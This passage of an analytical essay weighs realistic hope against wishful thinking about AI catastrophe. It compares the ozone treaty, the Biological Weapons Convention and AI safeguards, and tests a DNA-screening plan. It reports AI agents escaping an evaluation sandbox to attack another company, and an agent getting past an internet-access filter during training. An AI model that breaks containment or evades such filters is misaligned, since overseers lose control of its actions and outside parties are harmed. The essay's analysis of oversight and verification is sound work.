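Some critics think that feelings distort the judgement of people who forecast an AI catastrophe. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction and power, told The Irish Times in September 2026 that forecasts are guesses influenced by people's desires. She suspects that some forecasters predict doom partly as a marketing strategy. She also thinks that panic over such forecasts adds to the danger, because frightened people may become paralysed or hand power to whoever promises safety.

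Her remark about desire is a weaker objection than it sounds. Few people want everyone to die, so desire would ordinarily lower their estimates of the risk. A company might profit from seeming to build something dangerously powerful, but that would explain its public statements better than its engineers' beliefs. Her worry about panic is stronger, though it concerns how forecasts affect people rather than whether they are true.

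The economist Robin Hanson has a different explanation, which doesn't assume bad motives. A good outcome often requires many things to go right, so a single failure can be enough to cause a bad one. When people think about tomorrow, their hopes and fears are about equal, because bad outcomes are rare. When they think about the whole world over fifty years, they can combine far more of what they know into frightening scenarios, and knowing more gives them more to combine.

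Suppose someone can name 20 things that might go wrong with AI, each with a 5% chance. If they are independent, at least one will go wrong about 64% of the time. If any one of these failures would be fatal, the calculation is sound and her fear is accurate. It misleads her only if most of the failures are survivable, or if she leaves out what people would do to correct them. Hanson has described how people could come to worry too much, but someone still has to check whether they do. He also grants that investors are betting on great hopes for AI, so imagination evidently raises hopes too.

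Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* notes that in the past century, large numbers of people have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming to destroy civilization, but civilization has survived. The essay traces such predictions to the years after the First World War, when writers everywhere began to predict that the next war would end civilization. Earlier generations had lived through the arrival of railways and electric light without any such popular fear. This pattern suggests that something besides the evidence makes these predictions attractive, although the essay accepts that people should judge each one on its merits.

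The usual reply to optimism based on past survival is that people can only look back on dangers they survived. Suppose 100 planets each face five dangers, and each danger has a 20% chance of wiping out the inhabitants. About 33 planets would come through, each with a perfect record of survival. If each danger carried a 1% risk instead, about 95 planets would come through with the same record. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their own existence as evidence that the risks were low.

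The reply works only for extinction. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is some evidence about the risk. A more useful reply is that people often acted on the warnings. Palladium itself credits the fear of the 1920s with the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. Those measures did not prevent the Second World War, in which bombers destroyed cities much as some of the prophets had foretold. Governments had more success when they later agreed to stop making the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. Anyone who listed that warning as a failed prophecy would be counting the success against the people who gave it.

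### Who gains from good news

Motives could also distort the judgement of companies that develop AI. They need investors, customers and permission to continue, all of which are easier to get if the product seems safe. Véliz makes this point herself. She thinks executives may overrate how far their fortunes and bunkers would protect them, and says that many of them are gambling with other people's lives more than their own. Engelmann and colleagues found that people were most likely to misread evidence when it was ambiguous, as the results of a safety test can be.

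Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with AI expertise, who rated their agreement on a five-point scale that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Those in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Most academics have less money at stake than people in industry, so commercial interest can't explain most of the gap between industry and safety researchers. Safety researchers also have a stake, since their jobs depend on there being a danger. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, and only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied.

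Field found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew more. Or perhaps people who find the danger implausible don't bother to read about it, just as most people who reject astrology have never learned to cast a horoscope.

### What the extinction forecasts can show

Published forecasts differ enormously. The Irish Times reported the first four estimates below, and Field the last two.

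| Source of the estimate | Event | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 forecasters with strong records | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| The same forecasters | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| A whistleblower from Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 2030 | Over 10% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | AI causes an existential catastrophe | No date | About 0% |
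| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | AI causes an existential catastrophe | No date | 99% |

The estimates cover different events and dates, which accounts for some of the spread, but it is still too wide for wishful thinking to explain much of it. The odds at 30.5% are about 115 times the odds at 0.38%, whereas Clara, an extreme case, shifted her odds by a factor of 13.5. In the experiments, people's wishes changed their probability estimates by a percentage point or two, if at all.

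Véliz suspects that the forecasters with strong records are closer to the truth, but thinks that such a spread of estimates mainly shows that nobody knows. Neither group can claim to be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts with known results. Human extinction would provide only one result, and nobody would be alive to check the forecasts against it. Survival would be only weak evidence. If one group had put the chance of extinction by a certain date at 0.38% and another had put it at 30.5%, and humanity survived past that date, the evidence would favour the first group by only 1.4 to 1.

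Their record on shorter-term questions is some help. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament behind the 0.38% figure, checked the tournament's early forecasts in 2025. The forecasters with strong records had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, but someone who misjudges how fast AI learns mathematics may still be right about whether it will kill people.

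### Evidence that could move both sides

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from hundreds of podcast interviews. They compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction and found that the two sides rarely disagree about present facts or values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and describe current technology similarly. They disagree about how quickly more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

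Those questions are easier to test than extinction is, but only if people say beforehand what would count as evidence. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's software agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The South Korean columnist Shin June-bong found the accounts shocking but warned against treating startling behaviour as proof that the worst will happen. An optimist can say that engineers discovered the attack and people recovered from it, while a pessimist can say that the agents ignored their limits and that the next ones will be more capable. Neither has to change their view, because neither had said in advance what an incident like this would show.

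The two sides could instead agree on a list of events for the next two years, such as whether a developer loses control of a system for more than a week, or whether a safety method that works on one model fails on its successor. Each side would publish its probabilities. Researchers could also ask all the forecasters how much they hope for or dread each result, and randomly assign some of them to picture the good outcome or the bad one before they answer. If the people who pictured safety gave higher odds of it than a control group and were wrong more often, that would be direct evidence that hope distorts judgement of this kind of risk. If the people who pictured disaster overestimated its odds just as badly, that would suggest fear distorts judgement as much as hope does, which would answer James's question.

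## How well safeguards have borne out the hopes placed in them

If Hu and Karnofsky are right to base hope on practical measures, then how well earlier safeguards worked is evidence of how much hope to place in a new one. Anyone can look up how those safeguards turned out, although there is no record of how often humanity survives a new kind of AI.

The treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, the treaty that banned biological weapons, and the safeguards around AI have very different records. Each can be judged by whether the people who needed to adopt the safeguard did so, whether they kept to it when it became burdensome, whether anyone else could check, and whether the danger fell.

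### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Sunlight breaks CFCs apart in the stratosphere, freeing chlorine that destroys ozone. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara recall in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (2020) that the threat proved far worse than forecast when a huge, unexpected hole appeared over Antarctica in spring.

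Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country has since ratified it. The first version was too weak, since it required members only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments then tightened it several times as the science improved and industry developed alternatives. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* reports that by 2010 all countries had agreed to more or less end production of the two most important CFCs.

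The *1987 Montreal Protocol* set timetables that manufacturers could plan around. As amended, it froze developed countries' use of the fumigant methyl bromide at its 1991 level from 1995. It then cut the limit to 75% of that level in 1999, 50% in 2001, 30% in 2003 and zero in 2005, with exceptions for critical uses. Developing countries had until 2015 to reach zero.

The treaty also made it expensive to stay out. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The treaty also provided for bans on importing products that contained CFCs. Suppose a country would save $20 million a year by sticking with CFCs, but earns $30 million a year selling refrigerators abroad. If a third of its customers live in member countries, staying out costs it $10 million in lost sales, so it stays out. Once 80% of them do, staying out costs $24 million,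 so it is better off joining. Each new member therefore gives the remaining outsiders another reason to join.

Poorer countries could still have refused on the grounds that richer ones had caused the problem. The treaty gave them later deadlines and set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching. Substitutes were also available. Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do very little. Some HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the treaty again to cut HFCs too.

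Members have mostly kept to the treaty. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that they have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. The best-known breach involved CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports unexpected CFC-11 emissions between 2012 and 2017, probably from illegal production, with eastern China responsible for around 60% of the increase. The breach could have become serious. According to the modelling in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, the hole should largely stop forming by 2065 if countries comply, but large and continuing CFC-11 emissions would delay that by well over a decade.

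Researchers caught the breach because they did not have to rely on government reports. Countries were reporting almost no CFC-11 production, but air-sampling instruments showed that emissions were rising. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reports that further measurements traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to their source region, and that emissions then fell substantially. It also says that the monitoring network has gaps too large for researchers to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

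An exemption in the treaty may now be doing more harm than violations of it. The treaty does not limit chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, so members could comply fully and still fall short of its goals. Governments allowed this use because they expected only about 0.5% of the chemicals to escape and production to decline. A study described in Down To Earth found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. These figures imply emissions about 19 times as large as governments would have expected if use had stayed at its 2000 level. The study estimates that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

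The danger from ozone depletion has fallen, but slowly, because CFCs last for decades or centuries in the air and old refrigerators and foam still leak them. NOAA expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Evidence that total ozone has begun to recover outside the Antarctic is still limited.

The ozone hole's size in a single year is a poor measure of progress. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, and a NASA scientist estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.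 The amount of chlorine in the air is a better basis for hope, because the treaty controls it and it has been falling steadily.

This progress may become harder to track. NOAA warned in 2022 that several satellite instruments would soon go out of service without replacements, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a similar warning from the World Meteorological Organization. With less monitoring, another illegal factory might go unnoticed for longer.

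### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Article I bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and was one of the three governments that looked after it. Nearly every country has now joined, so on the first question the convention did almost as well as the Montreal Protocol.

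But the convention had no inspectors. Under Article VI, a country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time the convention took effect, the Soviet government was building a secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

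In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military weapons laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson heard their account in the 1980s and thought it plausible, but he could only ask questions and could not visit the city to check. He and his colleagues were not able to visit until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when they worked out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

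Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and its deputy head, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. That year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military laboratories.

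For most of this time, nobody had proved a violation, but this was very weak evidence of compliance because outsiders were unlikely to expose a secret programme. Suppose an observer thought there was a 20% chance that a country had such a programme, and outsiders had a 5% chance of exposing it if it existed. If they found nothing, she should lower her estimate only to about 19%. If inspectors had an 80% chance of exposing it and found nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 5%.

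Governments spent years negotiating a system of checks on biological weapons, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The first objection has some force. Equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small team can hide its work in an ordinary-looking laboratory. No instrument can detect secret weapons programmes worldwide by sampling the air, as instruments can detect CFC-11.

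The Biological Weapons Convention has had a mixed effect on the danger. The United States gave up its biological weapons, and no government today openly claims a right to them. But the Soviet programme grew under the treaty, and may even have benefited from it because the United States had disarmed. Anyone who felt safer in 1980 because both superpowers had signed was wrong about the Soviet Union.

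### Technical safeguards for AI

AI developers use technical safeguards to keep their systems within limits. For example, they test each new model before release and run software agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop the agents from reaching outside systems.

OpenAI's sandbox failed in the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's technical report dates to July 11–13, 2026. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI was supposed to be watching its agents, but it worked out only on July 20 that they had probably been responsible.

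Containment failed again on a smaller scale. According to the Press Trust of India's account of a later OpenAI report, on September 20 an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run. The company adopted containment as a safeguard and tried to strengthen it, but it failed at least twice within about ten weeks.

Internal testing, another technical safeguard, seems to have worked. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. The tests gave OpenAI a reason to keep the model from the public, though they did not make the model itself safe.

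None of this shows whether the danger has fallen. Atmospheric scientists can measure chlorine in parts per trillion, but nobody has an equivalent measure of the danger from AI. A rise in reported incidents would be hard to interpret, and so would a year without any. More reports could mean that models are becoming harder to control, that companies are running more agents, or that companies are getting better at noticing and admitting failures.

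### Pledges, pauses and an accord

In 2023, Anthropic published a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, promising to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. This was one of the most specific voluntary safeguards, and people who hoped that companies would restrain themselves could point to it. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

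There is a serious argument for the change. If the most careful company stops while the others carry on, less careful companies will build the most powerful systems, and the world may be no safer. But anyone could have made this argument in 2023. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to apply even when rivals were close behind, which is when Anthropic withdrew it.

OpenAI's record that summer was better in some ways. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 1, it classified an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, as the first to reach the "Critical" level of danger in its cybersecurity rules. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited group, with restrictions on the most dangerous uses. After the September 20 incident,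 OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

The decisions to pause and to shelve a product are evidence that a company will sometimes give something up for safety. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, six months after dropping its pledge, so a company can evidently pause without having promised to. But both companies decided for themselves when to stop, what the pause covered and when it would end. Each also paused on its own after incidents involving its own models, whereas Hatfield-Dodds had hoped for a joint pause.

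Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. A company can announce that it has stopped training a model, but training happens inside its own data centres, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a run has stopped. In this respect, a pause at an AI company is more like the Biological Weapons Convention than the Montreal Protocol. Independent investigators did examine the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI and Anthropic both committed in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If those evaluators can see what is running and publish what they find, a pause will resemble the Biological Weapons Convention less.

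On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Because the accord includes most of the leading American developers, it partly addresses Anthropic's worry about rivals. But it is voluntary, courts cannot enforce it, and it does not bind companies in other countries. An auditor could eventually make it more than a promise, depending on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what happens after a bad report.

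### Laws on AI

A law can apply to every company in a market and remain in force even if one of them changes its mind. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

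The power to evaluate a model matters most for the third question, because it lets the Commission check a company's claims. The Act also works roughly like the trade rules in the Montreal Protocol, since a developer anywhere must comply if it wants European customers. But the Act does not control what a company does with a model it never sells in Europe, and the July attack came from agents in an internal test.

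In July 2026, before its rules for high-risk uses of AI had begun to apply, the EU postponed some of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. Those rules cover uses such as hiring, rather than general-purpose models, and a delay can give companies and regulators time to prepare properly. Still, the postponement shows that legislators will move a deadline when compliance looks hard, and they could do the same for the rules that matter more for preventing catastrophe.

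American states have also passed laws. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must register from November 2026. These laws mostly require disclosure rather than restrict what companies do. Disclosure could still help with checking companies' claims, because a false statement in a required disclosure carries a legal risk that one in a blog post does not.

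It is too early to say whether any of these laws has worked. A hopeful person can reasonably count their adoption as progress since 2023, but not yet as a reduction in the danger.

### What separated the cases

| Safeguard | Adopted? | Kept when costly? | Could outsiders check? | Did the danger fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | By every country | Mostly | Yes, by sampling the air | Yes, slowly |
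| Biological Weapons Convention | By nearly every country | Not by the Soviet Union | Hardly at all | In part |
| AI sandboxes and tests | By developers | Mixed: escapes, but one release shelved | Partly | No agreed measure |
| AI pledges and pauses | By individual companies | Mixed: one pledge dropped, several pauses | Mostly through company reports | Unknown |
| AI laws | By the EU and some US states | Too early, though some EU rules slipped | Regulators have some powers | Too early |

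Almost every government signed both treaties, so anyone who judged them by signatures would have been equally hopeful about each. Signing is the easiest part of a safeguard to observe and usually the part that makes the news, so it is also the easiest to overrate.

The biggest difference is that a country could break the Biological Weapons Convention in secret more easily than the Montreal Protocol. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so instruments in one country can detect emissions from a factory in another. Anthrax in a sealed laboratory can't be detected from outside until a filter fails. AI lies somewhere in between. Training a large model takes specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can try to track, and Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch" relies partly on such tracking. A company can much more easily hide what it does with the model afterwards.

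Incentives also differed. Substitutes made it cheap to give up CFCs. The Montreal Protocol's fund paid the countries that could least afford to switch, and its trade rules penalized countries that stayed out, a penalty that grew with each new member. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government that cheated could gain an advantage over rivals that had disarmed. An AI company that pauses alone is in a similar position to those rivals, and it stands to lose more customers the more of its competitors keep going.

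A safeguard can also start weak and become strong. The 1987 ozone treaty, as first written, would not have saved the ozone layer, but its members met regularly, read a scientific assessment at least every four years and tightened the limits. The biological weapons treaty, by contrast, has changed little since 1972. The ozone treaty's history is the best reason not to dismiss the White House accord or the state laws for being weak. It is also why Anthropic's change of policy is discouraging, since that safeguard became looser as the models became more capable.

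### Three cases chosen with hindsight

A sceptic could object that three cases prove very little, especially when the first is famous for succeeding and the second for failing. Anyone who knows the outcomes can pick out a few differences between the cases and call them the causes. The ozone treaty had substitutes for CFCs, trade rules, a fund and good monitoring, so we cannot tell from its success which of them mattered. It may have succeeded mainly because CFCs were a small part of the economy.

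These cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often safeguards work. Even if the two treaties had been picked at random and counted as one success and one failure, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The AI safeguards cannot narrow that range because most have no result yet.

A country may use banned weapons despite inspections, or give up weapons without them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, as the inspectors' own organization later concluded. The United States, on the other hand, destroyed its biological weapons without foreign inspectors.

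Two conclusions survive the objection because they don't depend on the choice of cases. Governments acted together to protect the ozone layer, and profitable industries changed what they made, which is enough to refute the fatalist claim that governments can never act together against a global danger from technology. It also takes only one failure to show that a great power's signature is not enough to make the world safe.

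The conclusion about checking also holds, because it follows from how evidence works and doesn't depend on how many treaties anyone studies. If a violation would probably stay hidden, hearing of none is little reason for hope. People can apply this reasoning without hindsight. Anyone who read the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 could see that it had no inspectors, 20 years before Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated it. When an AI company promises to pause, people can likewise ask, before the promise is tested, who outside the company would know if it kept training.

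## Tests that separate realistic hope from wishful thinking

People can ask who would notice a broken promise before anyone breaks it, and they can put similar questions to almost any hope. A hope is realistic if the person's credence follows the evidence, and if the hope would still affect what she does after an honest look at the odds. Eight tests can help her find out:

1. State the outcome so that people could see it fail.
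2. Write down a credence before asking how much you want the outcome, then compare it with similar past cases.
3. List the steps that must all succeed.
4. Name who will take each step, with what authority and by when.
5. Give good and bad news the same scrutiny.
6. Imagine that the plan has failed, and explain why.
7. Choose in advance a sign that would lower the hope.
8. Ask what you would do differently without the hope.

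A wishful thinker can perform all eight tests without taking them seriously. The hope that screening DNA orders will prevent the misuse of dangerous sequences is a good case to try the tests on, because people have a plan for it and nobody yet knows whether the plan will work.

### The plan to screen DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. Companies that screen orders compare them with known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. American companies have mostly done this voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at one such company, asks Congress for binding rules because a competitor that skips the checks may win the order.

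On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that goes part of the way. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. But it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, points out in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

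Congress could close that gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a January 2026 bill that would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. That bill and a similar one in the House were still pending in mid-November. California passed its own law in September. The European Union has proposed biosecurity safeguards as part of a Biotech Act, but according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*, full negotiations had not begun by mid-year.

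### Stating the hope and its odds

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets targets for DNA screening that can clearly be met or missed. By 2030, Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, wants more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The hope that "screening will keep us safe" can't be tested this way, because someone who holds it could count every quiet year as a success and call any attack an exception.

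People can state a target precisely and still miss what they care about. If 80% of providers screen orders and 90% of those catch a dangerous one, then 72% of all providers would refuse it, and a buyer who tried three at random would have a 63% chance of finding one that didn't. His chances would be lower if the first refusal led the police to him, so the duty to report suspicious orders matters a great deal. A campaigner who hopes only to reach the two percentages has a testable hope, but it could come true while determined buyers still obtained dangerous sequences. A better hope would be that in 2030, independent testers posing as customers will fail in at least 90 of 100 attempts to get a dangerous sequence in usable form.

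Someone who hopes a catastrophe will be avoided also needs a number for how likely that is, because people can agree on a phrase while having different odds in mind. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from one in five to four in five.

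Writing the number down first may not protect it from her wishes, because someone who has campaigned for screening for five years already knows what she wants and may write down the figure she gives to donors. She can also ask a colleague with nothing at stake for a figure. Giving a percentage probably helps too, since wishes distort yes-or-no predictions more.

Past cases are a better check. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported in 1994 that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55. In another of their experiments, students who recalled earlier assignments made realistic predictions only when they also had to explain how that experience applied to the current one. *Planning 101*, a forum post on this research, recommends comparing a plan with similar ones to correct the estimate and to find out where earlier plans got stuck.

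The new American screening policy was late. In May 2025, President Trump gave his science office 90 days to revise or replace the existing framework. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking whether a new one existed. The new framework came out after 18 months, six times as long as the order allowed. Guidance on an earlier screening standard was late too. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted that it had not appeared by October 2, eleven days before companies had to comply. Anyone who expects the new policy to take full effect on time in October 2027 should be able to explain why this deadline is different.

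Wishful thinking can easily affect which past cases people use to estimate a chance of success. Only a few in every hundred bills introduced in Congress become law, so a pessimist could give a universal screening law a 5% chance. Bills that both parties and the affected industry support do better, and the screening bill has both. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials have also supported it in an open letter, reported in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). An optimist could use these facts to justify a 60% chance. Neither comparison is wrong, but people should choose their comparisons before they look up the results, and they should try more than one.

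### Steps in a row and routes side by side

Suppose the hope for 2030 depends on three steps, with invented odds. The technical step, building software that reliably recognizes dangerous orders, has a 90% chance of success. The legal step, in which Congress makes every provider use such software, has a 60% chance if the software works. The institutional step, in which an agency tests the providers and punishes those that fail, has a 70% chance if the law passes. The chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%, so the plan will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed if the earlier ones do.

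People misjudge the odds of combined events even when they have nothing to hope for. Maya Bar-Hillel found in 1973 that most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red (about a 48% chance) than on drawing one once from a bag that is half red (50%). But they preferred that single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red (52%). They overestimated the chance of everything going right and underestimated the chance of succeeding at least once in several tries.

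A second route could therefore be worth more than it seems. Contract laboratories, which can turn ordered DNA into something usable, might refuse suspicious jobs, and Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on such services. Suppose this route alone has a 25% chance of stopping the testers. If it is independent of the first, both fail about 47% of the time (0.62 × 0.75), so at least one works about 53% of the time.

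But suppose the laboratories will refuse such jobs only if the same law requires them to. The law has a 60% chance of passing, so for the second route to have a 25% chance overall, it must have a 42% chance of working if the law passes (0.25 ÷ 0.6). The first route has a 63% chance if the law passes (0.9 × 0.7). Both routes would then fail about 22% of the time (0.37 × 0.58), so at least one would work 78% of the time. Multiplying by the law's 60% chance of passing gives a 47% chance overall that at least one route works.

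| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Screening alone | 38% |
| Screening plus an independent second route | 53% |
| Screening plus a second route that needs the same law | 47% |

Relying on the same law lowers the chance of success by six percentage points, because if Congress rejects it, both the plan and its backup fail. A planner who notices this can look for an option that doesn't need Congress, such as an agreement among the laboratories.

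A wishful thinker can list all three steps and give each of them 95%, which makes the plan look 86% likely. A pessimist can split the plan into ten steps and give each 90%, which makes it look only 35% likely, even if most of the later steps would be nearly certain once the early ones had succeeded. The figures are also rough, and if each of the three original odds could be ten points too high or too low, the plan's chance could be anywhere from 24% to 56%.

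### Who will do it

A step is unlikely to happen if nobody has the job of taking it. Monrad and colleagues say that their goal requires securing benchtop machines, but that as far as they can tell, nobody works on this full-time. They say so in a public advertisement for the job, which is a good use of the test.

Each step in a plan needs someone with the means to carry it out. The White House policy gives much of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to write the standards, verify the screening software and try to fool the companies that use it. But the policy makes these duties depend on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who is unsure whether the money will come. A planner who writes "NIST, by October 2027" has therefore not yet shown that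 NIST can do the work.

Legal authority can also be weak. The version of California's law that legislators were considering in June would fine a company up to $1,000 for a violation (California Senate Committee on Health, *AB 1864*, 2026), which a large company might hardly notice. It would also hold companies to the federal framework of September 2024 and no later version (California Assembly, *AB 1864*, 2026), although the federal government has since replaced that framework.

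Good evidence shows that specific plans help people act. In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests in which people decided when, where and how they would pursue a goal, and found that this planning improved their success in reaching it by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. But most participants were individuals with personal goals, and the tests measured whether they did what they intended, not whether they judged their chances more accurately. For an agency, asking for a specific plan is useful mainly because it reveals shortages of staff and money.

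### Looking for trouble

In November 2026, supporters of screening DNA orders had encouraging policy news from the White House and discouraging laboratory results, both reported by Monrad and colleagues. They wrote that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because new methods can assemble DNA from short pieces. A supporter who looks for flaws in the laboratory results should examine the details of the policy just as closely.

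Deciding to be fair does little to reduce bias. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. People told to be as fair as possible still rated the studies that agreed with them more highly. The bias largely disappeared among people told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite. Matching every piece of good news with a piece of bad news only imitates fairness. Both should get equal scrutiny, but a solid result should count for more than a rumour, whichever way it points.

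In a premortem, an exercise popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. Here, they would imagine that it is 2030 and the testers have obtained the DNA they wanted in half their attempts. Perhaps companies that sell only to private customers never started screening because the policy did not require it. The testers may have used old benchtop machines, which worry Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University because the policy applies only to new ones. Or they may have ordered from abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts about 34% of the world's DNA providers in China. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that American rules could still spread if foreign companies had to screen in order to sell in the United States, much as the ozone treaty's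 trade rules led countries to join.

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their reputation suggests. In *The premortem*, Collins traces a popular claim about them to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event if they imagined it had certainly happened. Klein later described this as a 30% increase in the ability to *correctly identify* reasons, but the study did not assess how good the reasons were. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem lowered their confidence more than other ways of criticizing the plan did.

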